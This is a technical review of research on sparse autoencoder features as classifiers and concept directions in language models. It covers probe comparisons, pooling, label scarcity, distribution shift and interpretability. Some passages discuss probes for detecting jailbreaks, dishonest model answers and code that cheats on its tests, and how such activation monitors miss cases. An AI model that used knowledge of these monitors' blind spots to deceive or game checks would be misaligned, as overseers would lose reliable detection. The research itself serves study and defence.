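*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* reports the most favourable text results for SAE-based classifiers. The researchers encoded every token with Gemma Scope SAEs, summed each latent's activations over the text, converted each sum to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on these binary values. The tasks included detecting toxic comments, harmful prompts and jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training). These sparse probes often beat both a word-frequency classifier and a dense probe, with macro F1 (F1 averaged over the classes) above 0.8.

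The dense probe uses only the last token's activation, which may retain little information about an insult early in a comment, while the sparse probe uses information from every token. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the SAE with the effect of pooling. A dense probe on activations summed or averaged over all tokens would separate the two. The study also plots each model's SAE results against a single dense baseline, the best dense score on each task averaged over three models. The smaller 2B model may have lowered this average, making the baseline too low for a fair comparison with the 9B models' sparse features.

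The same work includes a classifier closer to a mean-code direction. It ranks latents by the difference between their class means, keeps the top 10, 20 or 50, and trains a logistic regression on them. On toxic comments in five languages, with different amounts of training data, F1 was 0.75–0.80 for these selected latents, 0.80–0.85 for the dense probe and 0.85–0.90 for all latents. The paper is inconsistent about this method. In one passage the selected latents consistently perform worse, but in the next they have a higher average F1 than the full set and vary less between settings. When classifiers were trained on one language and tested on another, the full set did particularly badly from German to Chinese. Classifiers trained on English lost 15% to 20% of their F1 in other languages.

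Another experiment tested whether probes could predict if Gemma-2-9B-IT would answer a factual question correctly, using only activations on the question and any accompanying passage. With the correct passage, sparse probes reached a macro F1 above 0.8. Features from the 2B model predicted the 9B model's correctness nearly as well as the 9B model's own features. Dense probes generally did worse, but the sparse and dense probes again used different pooling.

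Choi and Lim used patch-averaged SAE codes of CLIP activations to detect concepts in images. They tested this on six labelled datasets, covering objects, textures, backgrounds, facial attributes, emotions and actions, and found that the SAE beat two baselines that caption the images with a vision–language model (BLIP-2 or LLaVA-NeXT) and detect concepts from the captions.

Captions often omit plainly visible attributes, so these baselines are easy to beat. BLIP-2's F1 was 0.66 for actions but only 0.27 for facial attributes and 0.24 for emotions. On the same face dataset, Zaigrajew and colleagues got 0.49 with a dense difference of means and 0.56 with a dense support vector machine. These numbers are only roughly comparable because the image models and test procedures differ, but they suggest that a dense classifier would have been much harder to beat. Captions do have the advantage of requiring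 no labelled images.

### Baselines, pooling, latents and layers

The results disagree mostly because the baselines differed in strength. Sparse features outperformed captions and a probe limited to one token, but did worse, usually by a few hundredths of AUROC, when the dense method received the same labels and pooled input. Zaigrajew and colleagues cite Kantamneni and colleagues for the broader finding that replacing dense representations with SAE features usually lowers performance.

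Pooling matters most when a concept appears in a small part of a text. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) argues that reliable concept signals are concentrated in the highest-scoring tokens. If that is right, mean pooling and last-token pooling will both lose much of the signal. Summing before thresholding, as in the toxicity experiments, preserves strong signals from anywhere in the text, but more irrelevant latents also exceed the threshold in longer texts.

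The best number of latents varies by task. One well-chosen latent was nearly enough for the synthetic concepts in *AxBench*, many of which are about particular words or topics. For face attributes, 16 latents did as well as a regression over all of them. For toxicity, the full set at its best did better than the top 50, perhaps because toxic comments take many forms and each activates different latents. A mean-code direction should have the same advantage on varied concepts, though it cannot exclude irrelevant latents as a regularized probe can.

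The number of labelled examples affects the comparison between averaging and training. On faces, Zaigrajew and colleagues found that directions built from averages stopped improving at about 300 examples per class, while trained directions were still improving at 500. *AxBench* used only 72 per class, which gave the trained probe less data with which to outperform averaging.

The choice of layer can reverse the ranking of methods. In Gemma-2-9B, the dense difference of means scored 0.022 higher than the trained probe at layer 20 but 0.021 lower at layer 31. In the toxicity and safety tasks, SAE features from middle layers usually did slightly better than those from early or late layers. The image benchmark used only final representations.

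## Few labels, rare positives and changed data

Averaging seems well suited to small samples because it only requires estimating the means, while a logistic regression on Gemma-2-9B activations has 3,584 weights to fit. Image researchers also use averages when they have few labels per class. *SimpleShot* (2019) classifies new images by the nearest class mean, and *Diversity with Cooperation* (2019) reports that a more complex model does not necessarily do better. Both use dense features, so this advantage comes from averaging, not sparsity.

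Sparsity could also help when there are few labelled examples, because latents that never fire on them are exactly zero in the mean and add no noise. Suppose one latent fires on every positive and no negative, 5,000 irrelevant latents each fire on a random 1% of inputs, and every latent has the value 1 when it fires. The irrelevant latents add 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.5 on average to the dot product between an input and $\mu^+$, and the concept latent adds 1 if the input is positive. Averaging five positive examples instead of using one reduces the standard deviation of the irrelevant part from 0.71 to 0.32, which raises the AUROC from about 0.84 to about 0.98.

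This calculation assumes a latent that fires on every positive. A latent that fires on only 20% of positives has a $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$ chance of not firing on any of five positive examples, in which case its entry in the mean is zero. If a latent fires on a fraction $p$ of positives, the probability that it fires on none of $N$ examples is $(1-p)^N$. For a 95% chance of seeing it fire at least once, an analyst needs 14 examples if $p$ is 20%, 59 if it is 5% and 299 if it is 1%.

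The problem is worse when a concept is split across several latents. If each positive activates exactly one of five equally common latents, five examples include all five latents only 3.8% of the time. On average, about a third of new positives activate a latent that is missing from the mean and score no higher than negatives, so the AUROC averages 0.84 even without noise. A mean of dense activations is less affected if the five subtypes share a common direction in activation space, because every example contributes to estimating that direction.

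### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse probes help when labels are scarce, unbalanced or wrong, or when the inputs change. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball and whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each prompt, they took the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and encoded it with Gemma Scope SAEs of three widths, from 16,000 to a million latents.

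Their sparse probe is a logistic regression on 16 or 128 latents, not a cosine similarity with the mean code. The two methods are related because they selected the latents with the largest absolute difference between $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$. They compared these probes with five kinds of classifier on the dense activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

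If an analyst tries many SAEs and reports the one with the best test score, some will win by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitated a practitioner who must choose a method before seeing the test data. For each task they picked the dense classifier with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. Then they added the SAE probes to the options and repeated the procedure. The value of the SAE probes is

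$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of dense and sparse}) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of dense}),$$

where "best" refers to the validation data. $\Delta$ is negative when a sparse probe looks better in validation but does worse on the test. This procedure needs validation data that resembles the test data. With wrong labels or changed inputs it does not, so in those conditions the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with dense logistic regression.

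| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | An SAE probe chosen on 14 of 113 tasks; average AUROC slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | Positives from 5% to 95% of the data | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | SAE probe worse on average |
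| Covariate shift | Eight tasks with altered test inputs | SAE probe often worse |

The results for the smallest samples are harder to interpret because many methods score perfectly in validation, and the procedure broke ties in favour of an SAE probe. A bad pick could therefore hide a useful sparse probe. But when the researchers skipped this procedure and compared the best sparse probe with the best dense one, the dense probe was still better on average in every condition. They also found no consistent advantage for SAE probes on Llama-3.1-8B, where they repeated every test except the one with altered inputs.

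Using one layer for every task may have put the sparse probes at a disadvantage. The researchers chose layer 20 because the dense classifiers did best there. A concept might be represented by a few clear latents at another layer but only by many weak signals at layer 20, which a probe limited to 16 latents cannot combine as a dense classifier can. Selecting from several layers separately for each method would be fairer, though it is unclear how much this would change the averages.

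SAE width made little difference, but SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, and on almost all tasks accuracy rose steadily with the number of latents the probe used. This is mildly encouraging for mean codes, which keep every latent. It also suggests that a single latent is enough for few of these tasks.

### Early gains that disappeared

In an earlier online post covering more than 60 datasets, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels reached a more favourable conclusion. SAE probes beat the best dense classifier in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the training labels flipped, SAE probes won on more than 40% of the datasets, and at higher noise levels they won on more than 60%. Kantamneni and Engels suggested that a probe with only a few meaningful inputs has little capacity to fit wrong labels.

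The two researchers later added a note that their results had become "substantially more negative". The early figures counted wins, which can mislead. SAE probes won by the largest margins on small samples, but they also lost by the largest margins there. In addition, the post used the SAE that had won most often on test data. (It chose the best dense classifier on test data too, which worked in the other direction.)

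Kantamneni and colleagues studied real label errors in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, a single latent that fires on ungrammatical text matched the models' majority judgments more often than a 128-latent probe did, and both did considerably better than dense logistic regression. Across all the sentences, the three classifiers had about the same accuracy. The comparison on disputed sentences alone favours the single latent, because a classifier that follows the original labels less closely will do better wherever those labels are wrong. The models' judgments are also uncertain, since linguistics students had disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

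Pooling produced another gain that shrank. On 60 of the datasets, SAE probes that used only the last token beat the dense classifiers 2.2% of the time. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%. But the dense classifiers still saw only the last token. The researchers then added a dense attention probe, which learns two vectors, $q$ and $v$. It computes

$$\sum_t w_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(x_t \cdot q)}{\sum_s \exp(x_s \cdot q)},$$

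so $q$ determines how much each token counts and $v$ determines what the probe reads from it. With this probe among the options, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Converting the pooled latents to zeros and ones, as in the toxicity experiments of the previous section, made the SAE probes worse.

### A handful of positives and many negatives

Someone monitoring an AI system for rare misbehaviour may have thousands of normal examples and three bad ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied this situation in a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B activations to detect spam e-mail, using 1,750 negatives, and on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct activations to detect dishonest answers, using 340 negatives. For each number of positives, they also trained probes with an equal number of negatives, and compared the two approaches on balanced test sets.

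They tested an attention probe, as well as linear, SAE and cosine probes with four ways of pooling tokens each. The SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 1,024 latents with the largest mean differences. The cosine probe applied the difference-of-cosines rule to dense activations, so the experiment did not test that rule on sparse codes.

The table shows the average effect of the extra negatives on the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall is measured at a 1% false positive rate.

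| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam e-mail | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam e-mail | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages, after training on e-mail | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages, after training on e-mail | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

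For a difference of means, the arithmetic of averaging explains both the gain and its limit. If an entry has variance $\sigma^2$ in both groups, the variance of the estimated difference is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{N^+} + \frac{1}{N^-}\right).$$

With five positives and five negatives, this is $0.4\sigma^2$. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, it is $0.2006\sigma^2$, almost the same as with ten of each. Unlimited negatives therefore help about as much as doubling both groups. They cannot restore a latent missing from $\mu^+$, because negatives don't show which latents the unseen positives would activate. With 100 positives the noise is small, which fits the much smaller changes in AUROC at 50–150 positives.

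The kinds of probe differed more when Tyagi and Heimersheim enlarged the positive group with imitations written by GPT-4o-mini. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Adding more had different effects:

- SAE probes kept improving even when the positive group was 10 or 20 times its original size.
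- Linear probes improved moderately, and the gain tapered off at the highest ratios.
- Cosine probes got much worse.

Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that repetitive synthetic examples shift the class mean. When the set of positives grows to 20 times its original size, 95% of them are synthetic, and each counts as much as a real one in the mean. A mean-code direction would have the same weakness. Attention probes had a lower AUROC with many negatives, but they often reached high recall when trained on balanced data.

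Both tasks were easier than real monitoring. Spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, and the researchers kept only examples that the model itself answered correctly.

### Inputs unlike the training examples

One task in the 113-dataset study is to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. Latent 122774 does this in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent does not fire on the French phrase at all. Subhash and Josh attribute this kind of failure to the Gemma SAEs' mostly English training data.

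A mean-code direction built from English examples would have a large entry for this latent, but the latent would add nothing to the cosine for a French sentence about a living room. A low cosine can therefore mean either that the input lacks the concept or that it expresses the concept through other latents. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* draws a similar distinction for SAE features in general, and notes that a detector with few false alarms on unfamiliar negatives does not necessarily recognize the concept reliably.

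Deleting latents whose descriptions seemed irrelevant helped only a little. For three tasks, a language model ranked the top eight latents by how relevant their descriptions seemed. Keeping only the latent ranked most relevant raised AUROC on the altered inputs by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it. On the third, deciding whether a historical figure was a politician, deleting latents did not help. In the living-room task, the latent that did best on French had a description that mentions laboratory equipment, and the language model had ranked that latent last.

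Sparse probes usually do worse in other tests with changed data too. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts and tested them on prompts from different distributions. Linear probes on activations beat SAE probes, and the team cut back its basic research on SAEs partly because of this result. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) evaluates detectors of malicious prompts on whole datasets left out of training. Their AUROC was 0.912 with dense activations and 0.838 with SAE features.

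*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests probes on data where familiar concepts appear in new combinations. Probes trained on SAE codes did no better than probes trained on the original activations, and sometimes did worse. The best results came from probes on codes found by an iterative search that used the true feature directions. A good sparse code can therefore help with new combinations, but the SAEs in this experiment did not produce one.

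### Monitoring with pooled latents

In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI obtained better results for SAE probes on long passages. They trained an SAE with 512,000 latents on GPT-4o activations and took each latent's maximum over the tokens. They then selected the 1,000 latents with the largest mean differences between classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions, and to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

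Given enough labels, these sparse probes did better than a dense probe on the last token of the passage. With few labels, the best method was to add a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the passage and train a dense probe on the last token of the whole prompt. This method takes extra computation for every passage, whereas the SAE probe can use activations the model has already computed.

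Maximum pooling accounts for much of the sparse probes' success. Tillman and Mossing found that it improved SAE probes substantially but made dense probes worse. The maximum preserves a latent's signal even when the latent is active on only a few tokens. The entries of a residual-stream activation have no individual meaning, so their maxima combine values from unrelated tokens. Pooling the encoder's outputs from before the activation function worked equally well, so the gain came from the directions the encoder had learned, and setting small values to zero contributed little.

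The exception was the film reviews, where the pooled SAE probe did worse than the last-token probes when there were few labels. Tillman and Mossing think the last token already summarizes the sentiment and the other tokens mainly add noise. Using the SAE on the last token alone narrowed the gap, which supports this explanation.

They did not include a dense attention probe. In the 113-dataset study, adding that baseline removed more than half of the pooled SAE probes' wins. Their sparse probes generalized worse than dense last-token probes in two of four tests with changed data. The gap was clearest when they trained on English passages and tested on other languages. The methods performed more similarly when the data changed from single messages to multi-turn conversations.

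### Personal data at Rakuten

The best result for SAEs on changed data comes from a commercial system. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes how it detects names, addresses, phone numbers and e-mail addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. For privacy reasons, the developers trained it only on synthetic messages, but it had to work on real ones in English and Japanese.

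The detector runs each message through Llama 3.1 8B, encodes every token with an SAE of 32,768 latents and classifies the token with a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Goodfire compared it with boosted decision trees on the dense activations, attention probes on both the dense activations and the SAE codes, and a smaller language model that the developers had fine-tuned for the task. On real messages, the random forest on SAE codes found more of the personal data than the other probes. It did as well as the fine-tuned model at finding each item's exact boundaries but worse when partial matches counted. On synthetic test data, SAE probes did better in Japanese and in mixed text but not in English alone. They also usually did better, including in English, when some of the training labels were wrong.

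Goodfire sells interpretability work and wrote the report with Rakuten, so it has a commercial interest in a favourable result. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the real messages are private. The detector reportedly costs 10 to 500 times less than asking a large language model to judge the messages, but much of that saving does not depend on SAEs. Goodfire notes that dense probes on the same small model would cost about the same as the detector.

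A decision tree splits the data on one input at a time, which suits codes whose entries have separate meanings better than activations whose axes are arbitrary. This could help explain why the decision trees trained on dense activations generalized worse, but not why the attention probes did. Since a random forest is nonlinear, the result is not evidence that a single direction in code space would transfer equally well.

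Goodfire offers several explanations for why its results differ from earlier work. Its SAE has eight latents for each entry in the activation, compared with about 32 in most earlier studies, so it should split concepts less. The task is to label individual tokens instead of whole prompts, and the change from synthetic to real data may be larger than in other tests. Much of the text is Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B handles less well. The SAE's training data also included Japanese, while the Gemma SAE in the living-room test was trained mostly on English. This difference in training data may explain much of the contrast between the results, although neither experiment isolates its effect.

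### Conditions that favour sparse directions

Subhash and Josh found that whether a single latent can do the task alone roughly predicts how well a sparse probe compares with a dense one. Such a latent should also help a mean-code direction, because it appears in the mean after very few examples. Specific phrases and narrow topics are the most likely to have one. Concepts with many subtypes need more examples, chosen to cover the subtypes.

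Sparse codes also have an advantage when only a few tokens of a long text contain the evidence and a dense attention probe is impractical, perhaps because there are too few labels to train one. Maximum pooling of the codes needs no extra training. If the classifier will be used on changed data, the SAE's own training data should cover the languages and formats of the new inputs.

Results on the 113 datasets suggest that having few labels is not enough to give sparse probes an advantage over dense ones. The gains with many negative examples come from two tasks and largely disappear when probes trained on e-mails are applied to text messages. The evidence that training on synthetic data can work for real data comes from one company's detector. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that the favourable and unfavourable results need not contradict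 each other, because the studies used different set-ups.

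## What a concept direction reveals about the model

Because a cosine score is a sum over latents, an analyst can list the latents behind a classifier's decision, with the contribution $c_i = z_i v_i / (\lVert z \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert)$ of each. Only latents active in the input contribute, so if 50 latents are active on a token, the list for that token has at most 50 entries, however wide the SAE is. A dense direction for Gemma-2-2B would give 2,304 terms, none of them meaningful on its own.

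Take the difference of mean codes from the worked example, (2, 2, 0, −3), and a news report about a footballer's operation with the code (3, 1, 3, 2). Its score is 0.10:

| Latent | Value in the report | Entry in the direction | Contribution | Score if the latent were zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical terms | 3 | 2 | +0.30 | −0.26 |
| Hospitals | 1 | 2 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Formal English | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
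| Sport | 2 | −3 | −0.30 | 0.45 |

The low score comes from the sport latent cancelling the clinical-terms latent. The last column differs slightly from what the contributions suggest, because removing a latent also shortens the code. If $s$ is the original score, the score without latent $i$ is

$$\frac{s - c_i}{\sqrt{1 - z_i^2/\lVert z \rVert^2}}.$$

This is why removing the formal-English latent changes the score even though its contribution is zero.

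### Finding a spurious cue

Such a list is most useful when a latent near the top is unrelated to the concept. One dataset that Kantamneni and colleagues tested contains texts by people and by ChatGPT-3.5. Latent 105150 alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The probes read only the last token of each text, and the researchers found that this token was more often a full stop in the ChatGPT texts and more often a space in the human texts. A direction built from these texts would partly detect how a text ends.

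Smith and colleagues found a similar problem while building their detector of harmful intent. They inspected the latents whose mean activations differed most between harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another. One of the best latents responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Suppose a direction built from this data has an entry of 1 for a weapons latent and −1.5 for the question-mark latent. If a harmful request is phrased as a question and both latents have an activation of 2, they contribute 0.39 and −0.59 to its cosine similarity with the direction. The request scores −0.20, so the classifier misses it, and the list of contributions shows that the question-mark latent is the cause.

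Smith and colleagues removed the formatting differences before comparing probes, so the discovery also helped their dense probe. They also point out that the SAE doesn't have to be trained on the model the final classifier will monitor, since the formatting differences are in the data. A list of latents can therefore reveal more about the labelled examples than about the model.

### When the descriptions are wrong

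The contributions are exact, but an analyst usually interprets them using automatic descriptions of the latents, and these descriptions are often wrong. In another of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, latent 50817 identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The best latent for identifying headlines published during the Obama administration had an AUROC of 0.782 and a description about strings of numbers and mathematical notation. Someone who read only the descriptions would probably reject both latents, even though the first is a good detector with a wrong description. The second may really respond to numbers, in which case it is a spurious cue.

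Even if the descriptions are unreliable, the analyst can still use the list to choose which latents to investigate. The analyst can read the labelled examples on which each of these latents fires, then test the suspected cue without relying on the descriptions, for example by counting final full stops. The analyst can also edit the inputs, such as by turning a question into an instruction, and see whether the score changes. Setting a latent's entry in the direction to zero and rescoring held-out data shows how much the classifier depends on that latent.

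The list can also be incomplete. If a cue affects hundreds of latents slightly, none of them will stand out.

### Presence, representation and use

A working classifier can tempt an analyst to make three claims about the model, each of which needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The information is present in the activations | Accuracy on held-out examples, including ones without the likely confounds |
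| The model represents the concept this way | The same latents or direction recur across datasets and independently trained SAEs, and do better than SAEs with random parts |
| The model uses this representation | Changing it alters the output as predicted, by more than similar changes elsewhere, without breaking the model |

The presence of information about a concept in the activations is the easiest thing to establish, and it reveals the least about the model. The word-count classifier in *AxBench* did well without using any activations, and when a text's words carry information about a concept, the activations computed from them usually will too.

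Many directions can classify the same data, so high accuracy does not single out one representation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows this with logistic regression probes for truth. As regularization strength varied, training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00, but the 30 latents with the largest weights changed. At the strongest setting, the overlap with the unregularized probe's top 30 (the number of latents in both lists divided by the number in at least one) was 0.07. A mean code has no regularization setting, so the same SAE and examples always give the same list, but this reproducibility is not evidence that the model organizes the concept in the same way.

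Testing whether a model uses a concept direction requires an intervention, such as ablation or steering. In an ablation, researchers remove the direction from the activation and let the model continue, which tests whether the model was relying on it. In steering, they add the direction to the activation, which tests whether the model's output changes. The output might change even if the model rarely uses that direction without steering.

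### Taking a truthfulness probe apart

Tiwari and colleagues used ablation to test which parts of a truth probe affect the model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct 1,600 factual statements on topics such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". Their probe is a published dense direction at layer 20 that separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The direction comes from a regression on whether each statement is true and whether it is negated. When the four combinations of truth and negation are equally common, this regression gives the same direction as a difference of means.

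To connect the dense direction $w$ to latents, they used the SAE's decoder:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot e.$$

One ranking of the 16,384 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE used $|w \cdot d_i|$, which measures how closely each decoder direction aligns with the probe. Another used how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in each latent. The top 100 latents of the two rankings had only 12 in common, though this is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. The overlap was between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 latents.

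The next test was to subtract groups of latents from the activations. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers with 16 latents and 27% with 54. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random latents changed 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the ablations had not simply broken it. Ranking the latents on half of the statements and testing them on the other half narrowed the gap between shared and probe-only latents (12.2% against 8.5%).

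A further comparison complicates the paper's title. It includes a group chosen by how much each latent contributes to the probe's score when its activation is taken into account:

| Group of 16 latents removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
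| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the entire probe direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction affects behaviour, and 16 well-chosen latents had nearly the same effect. Alignment alone, which ignores whether a latent ever fires, was a poor guide to which latents matter. This mildly supports using the list of contributions $c_i$, because each contribution includes the latent's value. However, Tiwari and colleagues did not test directions built from mean codes, and their main results come from one model, one layer and one task.

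The ablations did not make the model more honest. Across 800 statements, removing 16 shared latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The imbalance is partly due to the model having originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but the rates also differed: 12% of "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of "False" answers. The latents seem to make the model more likely to answer "True", which is a narrower role than controlling deception.

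A second probe, for code that cheats on its tests, shows how breaking down a probe's score by latent can fail. In Qwen3-8B, only 26% of this probe's score came from the SAE's reconstruction, and 74% came from the error term $w \cdot e$. Removing 50 selected latents changed a third of the probe's predictions on reconstructed activations but only 2% on the original ones. A list of latents would have explained little of what this probe detected. A classifier on sparse codes has no error term, but it also cannot use the information that term contains.

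### Latents whose effects depend on context

Even a latent that affects the output may do so inconsistently. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, using three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents each. They distinguished latents tied to fixed information, such as the country a city is in, from latents tied to an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

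To find the second kind, they looked for latents that fired on at least 90% of the examples of a task. In one task, the model sees sets of arbitrary words, each with a label, and must give the label of a new list. Removing nine latents of a TopK SAE cut accuracy on this task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine random latents with similar activity left it at 94% on average. The model depends on these nine latents as a group.

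Hoang and colleagues then removed one latent at a time, in up to 64 different contexts, and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. At the SAE's own layer, removing latent $i$ always shifts the activation along the same line, by $-z_i d_i$. Later layers can turn that shift into a different change in each context. Of the 239 latents they selected across four tasks (counting a latent once per task), only three changed the output scores in one consistent direction. A latent that supports copying should affect the scores differently in different contexts, because copying "apple" and copying "car" require different tokens.

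Consistent effects were rare for factual latents too. Of 10,632 latents with enough data, only 25 had a single direction of effect. A larger share had effects confined to a few directions, from 14% in the ReLU SAE to 36% in the TopK SAE. These counts depend on the cutoffs the researchers chose, and many latents did not fit any of their categories.

Latents that fire on nearly every copying prompt would have large, stable entries in a mean code for "asks the model to copy". Such a direction could detect these prompts very well even though its latents have no fixed effect on the output. The experiment does not rule out that a whole direction, which combines many latents, has more consistent effects than the individual latents.

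### Steering with selected latents

In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use interventions to test whether latents that separate two classes of examples also help to change a model's behaviour. They score each latent by the difference between its two class means, divided by the sum of its within-class variances. They multiply the top $k$ latents by a factor $m$ between 10 and 100, reconstruct the activations, add back the reconstruction error, and compute a concept vector from the result.

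For the difference of means, the effect of these steps is easy to work out. If $I$ is the set of selected latents, the new vector is

$$(\bar{x}^+ - \bar{x}^-) + (m-1)\sum_{i \in I} (\mu_i^+ - \mu_i^-)\,d_i.$$

The method's concept direction is the ordinary dense direction plus a decoded difference of mean codes, restricted to the selected latents. This makes the selected part larger, so it reduces noise only in relative terms. The selection score divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation, so halving all of a latent's values doubles its score. The selection therefore favours latents that fire weakly.

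The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B towards six behaviours or attitudes, such as flattering the user, preferring immediate rewards and writing positive product reviews. They measured success as the increase in the share of 50 prompts on which the output showed the behaviour, as judged by GPT-4.1 mini. They report gains of 4 to 16 percentage points over the ordinary vectors. Their results show one smaller gain, of 2 points:

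| Behaviour | Difference of means | With selected latents | Linear probe | With selected latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18% | 24% | 10% | 22% |
| Accepting changes to its goals | 28% | 30% | 6% | 20% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 12% | 18% | 14% | 18% |
| Positive product reviews | 38% | 44% | 18% | 22% |
| Left-leaning political speech | 20% | 36% | 12% | 22% |
| Positive tweets | −2% | 2% | −2% | 8% |

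The selected latents did better in all twelve comparisons on Llama, but each comparison is noisy because, with 50 prompts, a gain of 4 points means two more successes. The researchers also tried 35 combinations of $k$ and $m$ on Llama. If they picked the best combination on the same 50 prompts, that choice could have produced part of the gain. On Gemma-2-2B, the selected latents did 14 points better in one comparison, 2 to 4 points better in six, the same in four and 2 points worse in one.

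A control experiment supports the choice of latents better than these gains do. For three of the behaviours, Zhao and colleagues also amplified latents outside the top $k$, and success generally fell as the amplification grew. The benefit therefore depends on which latents are amplified.

Classification results show that a latent's values differ between two groups of texts, which would also be true of a latent for final full stops. They can't show whether the model responds to the latent's direction. The steering results suggest that it does for some of the latents that separate the groups, but not that the model relies on these latents without steering. The steering experiments also tested decoded vectors rather than a cosine classifier.

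### Detecting known concepts or discovering unknown ones

Given the mixed results for SAEs as classifiers, some researchers argue that detection is the wrong use for them. In a position paper, Peng and colleagues distinguish tasks where people specify a concept in advance from tasks where the goal is to discover one. Detection and steering are of the first kind, and simple baselines usually beat SAEs at both. Finding out what makes people click on a news headline is of the second kind. Researchers train an SAE on embeddings of headlines, select the latents that predict clicks, and describe them. In work led by one of the position paper's authors, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly, and raters found them more helpful.

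Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a latent can miss half the examples of a concept, which makes it a poor detector, and still be useful for finding the concept. A researcher who gets the idea from the latent can then label data for the concept and check the hypothesis without the SAE. They do not claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts, and they acknowledge that others may consider tasks involving known concepts more important.

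Using a mean-code direction falls between the two kinds of task. The analyst starts with a known concept, but the list of latents can reveal something unexpected about the examples, as it did with the question marks.

Sam Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, defended readable classifiers even when the concept is known, in a discussion of the harmful-intent results. He attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding unanticipated problems, and more to controlling what a classifier relies on when no data can separate the intended cue from an unwanted one. His example is a classifier trained on biographies in which profession and gender go together. With readable latents, a person can identify the ones for gender and remove them without labelled examples in which profession and gender don't go together. In a concept direction, this means setting the entries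 for those latents to zero.

Marks also argued that the poor results of sparse probes on new data are weak evidence against SAEs, since even a perfect SAE might not make a sparse probe generalize better than a dense one. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. Another participant doubted that the biography problem would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. Marks noted that deleting gendered words works well on the biographies, which makes that example less impressive, though he thinks the general argument still holds.

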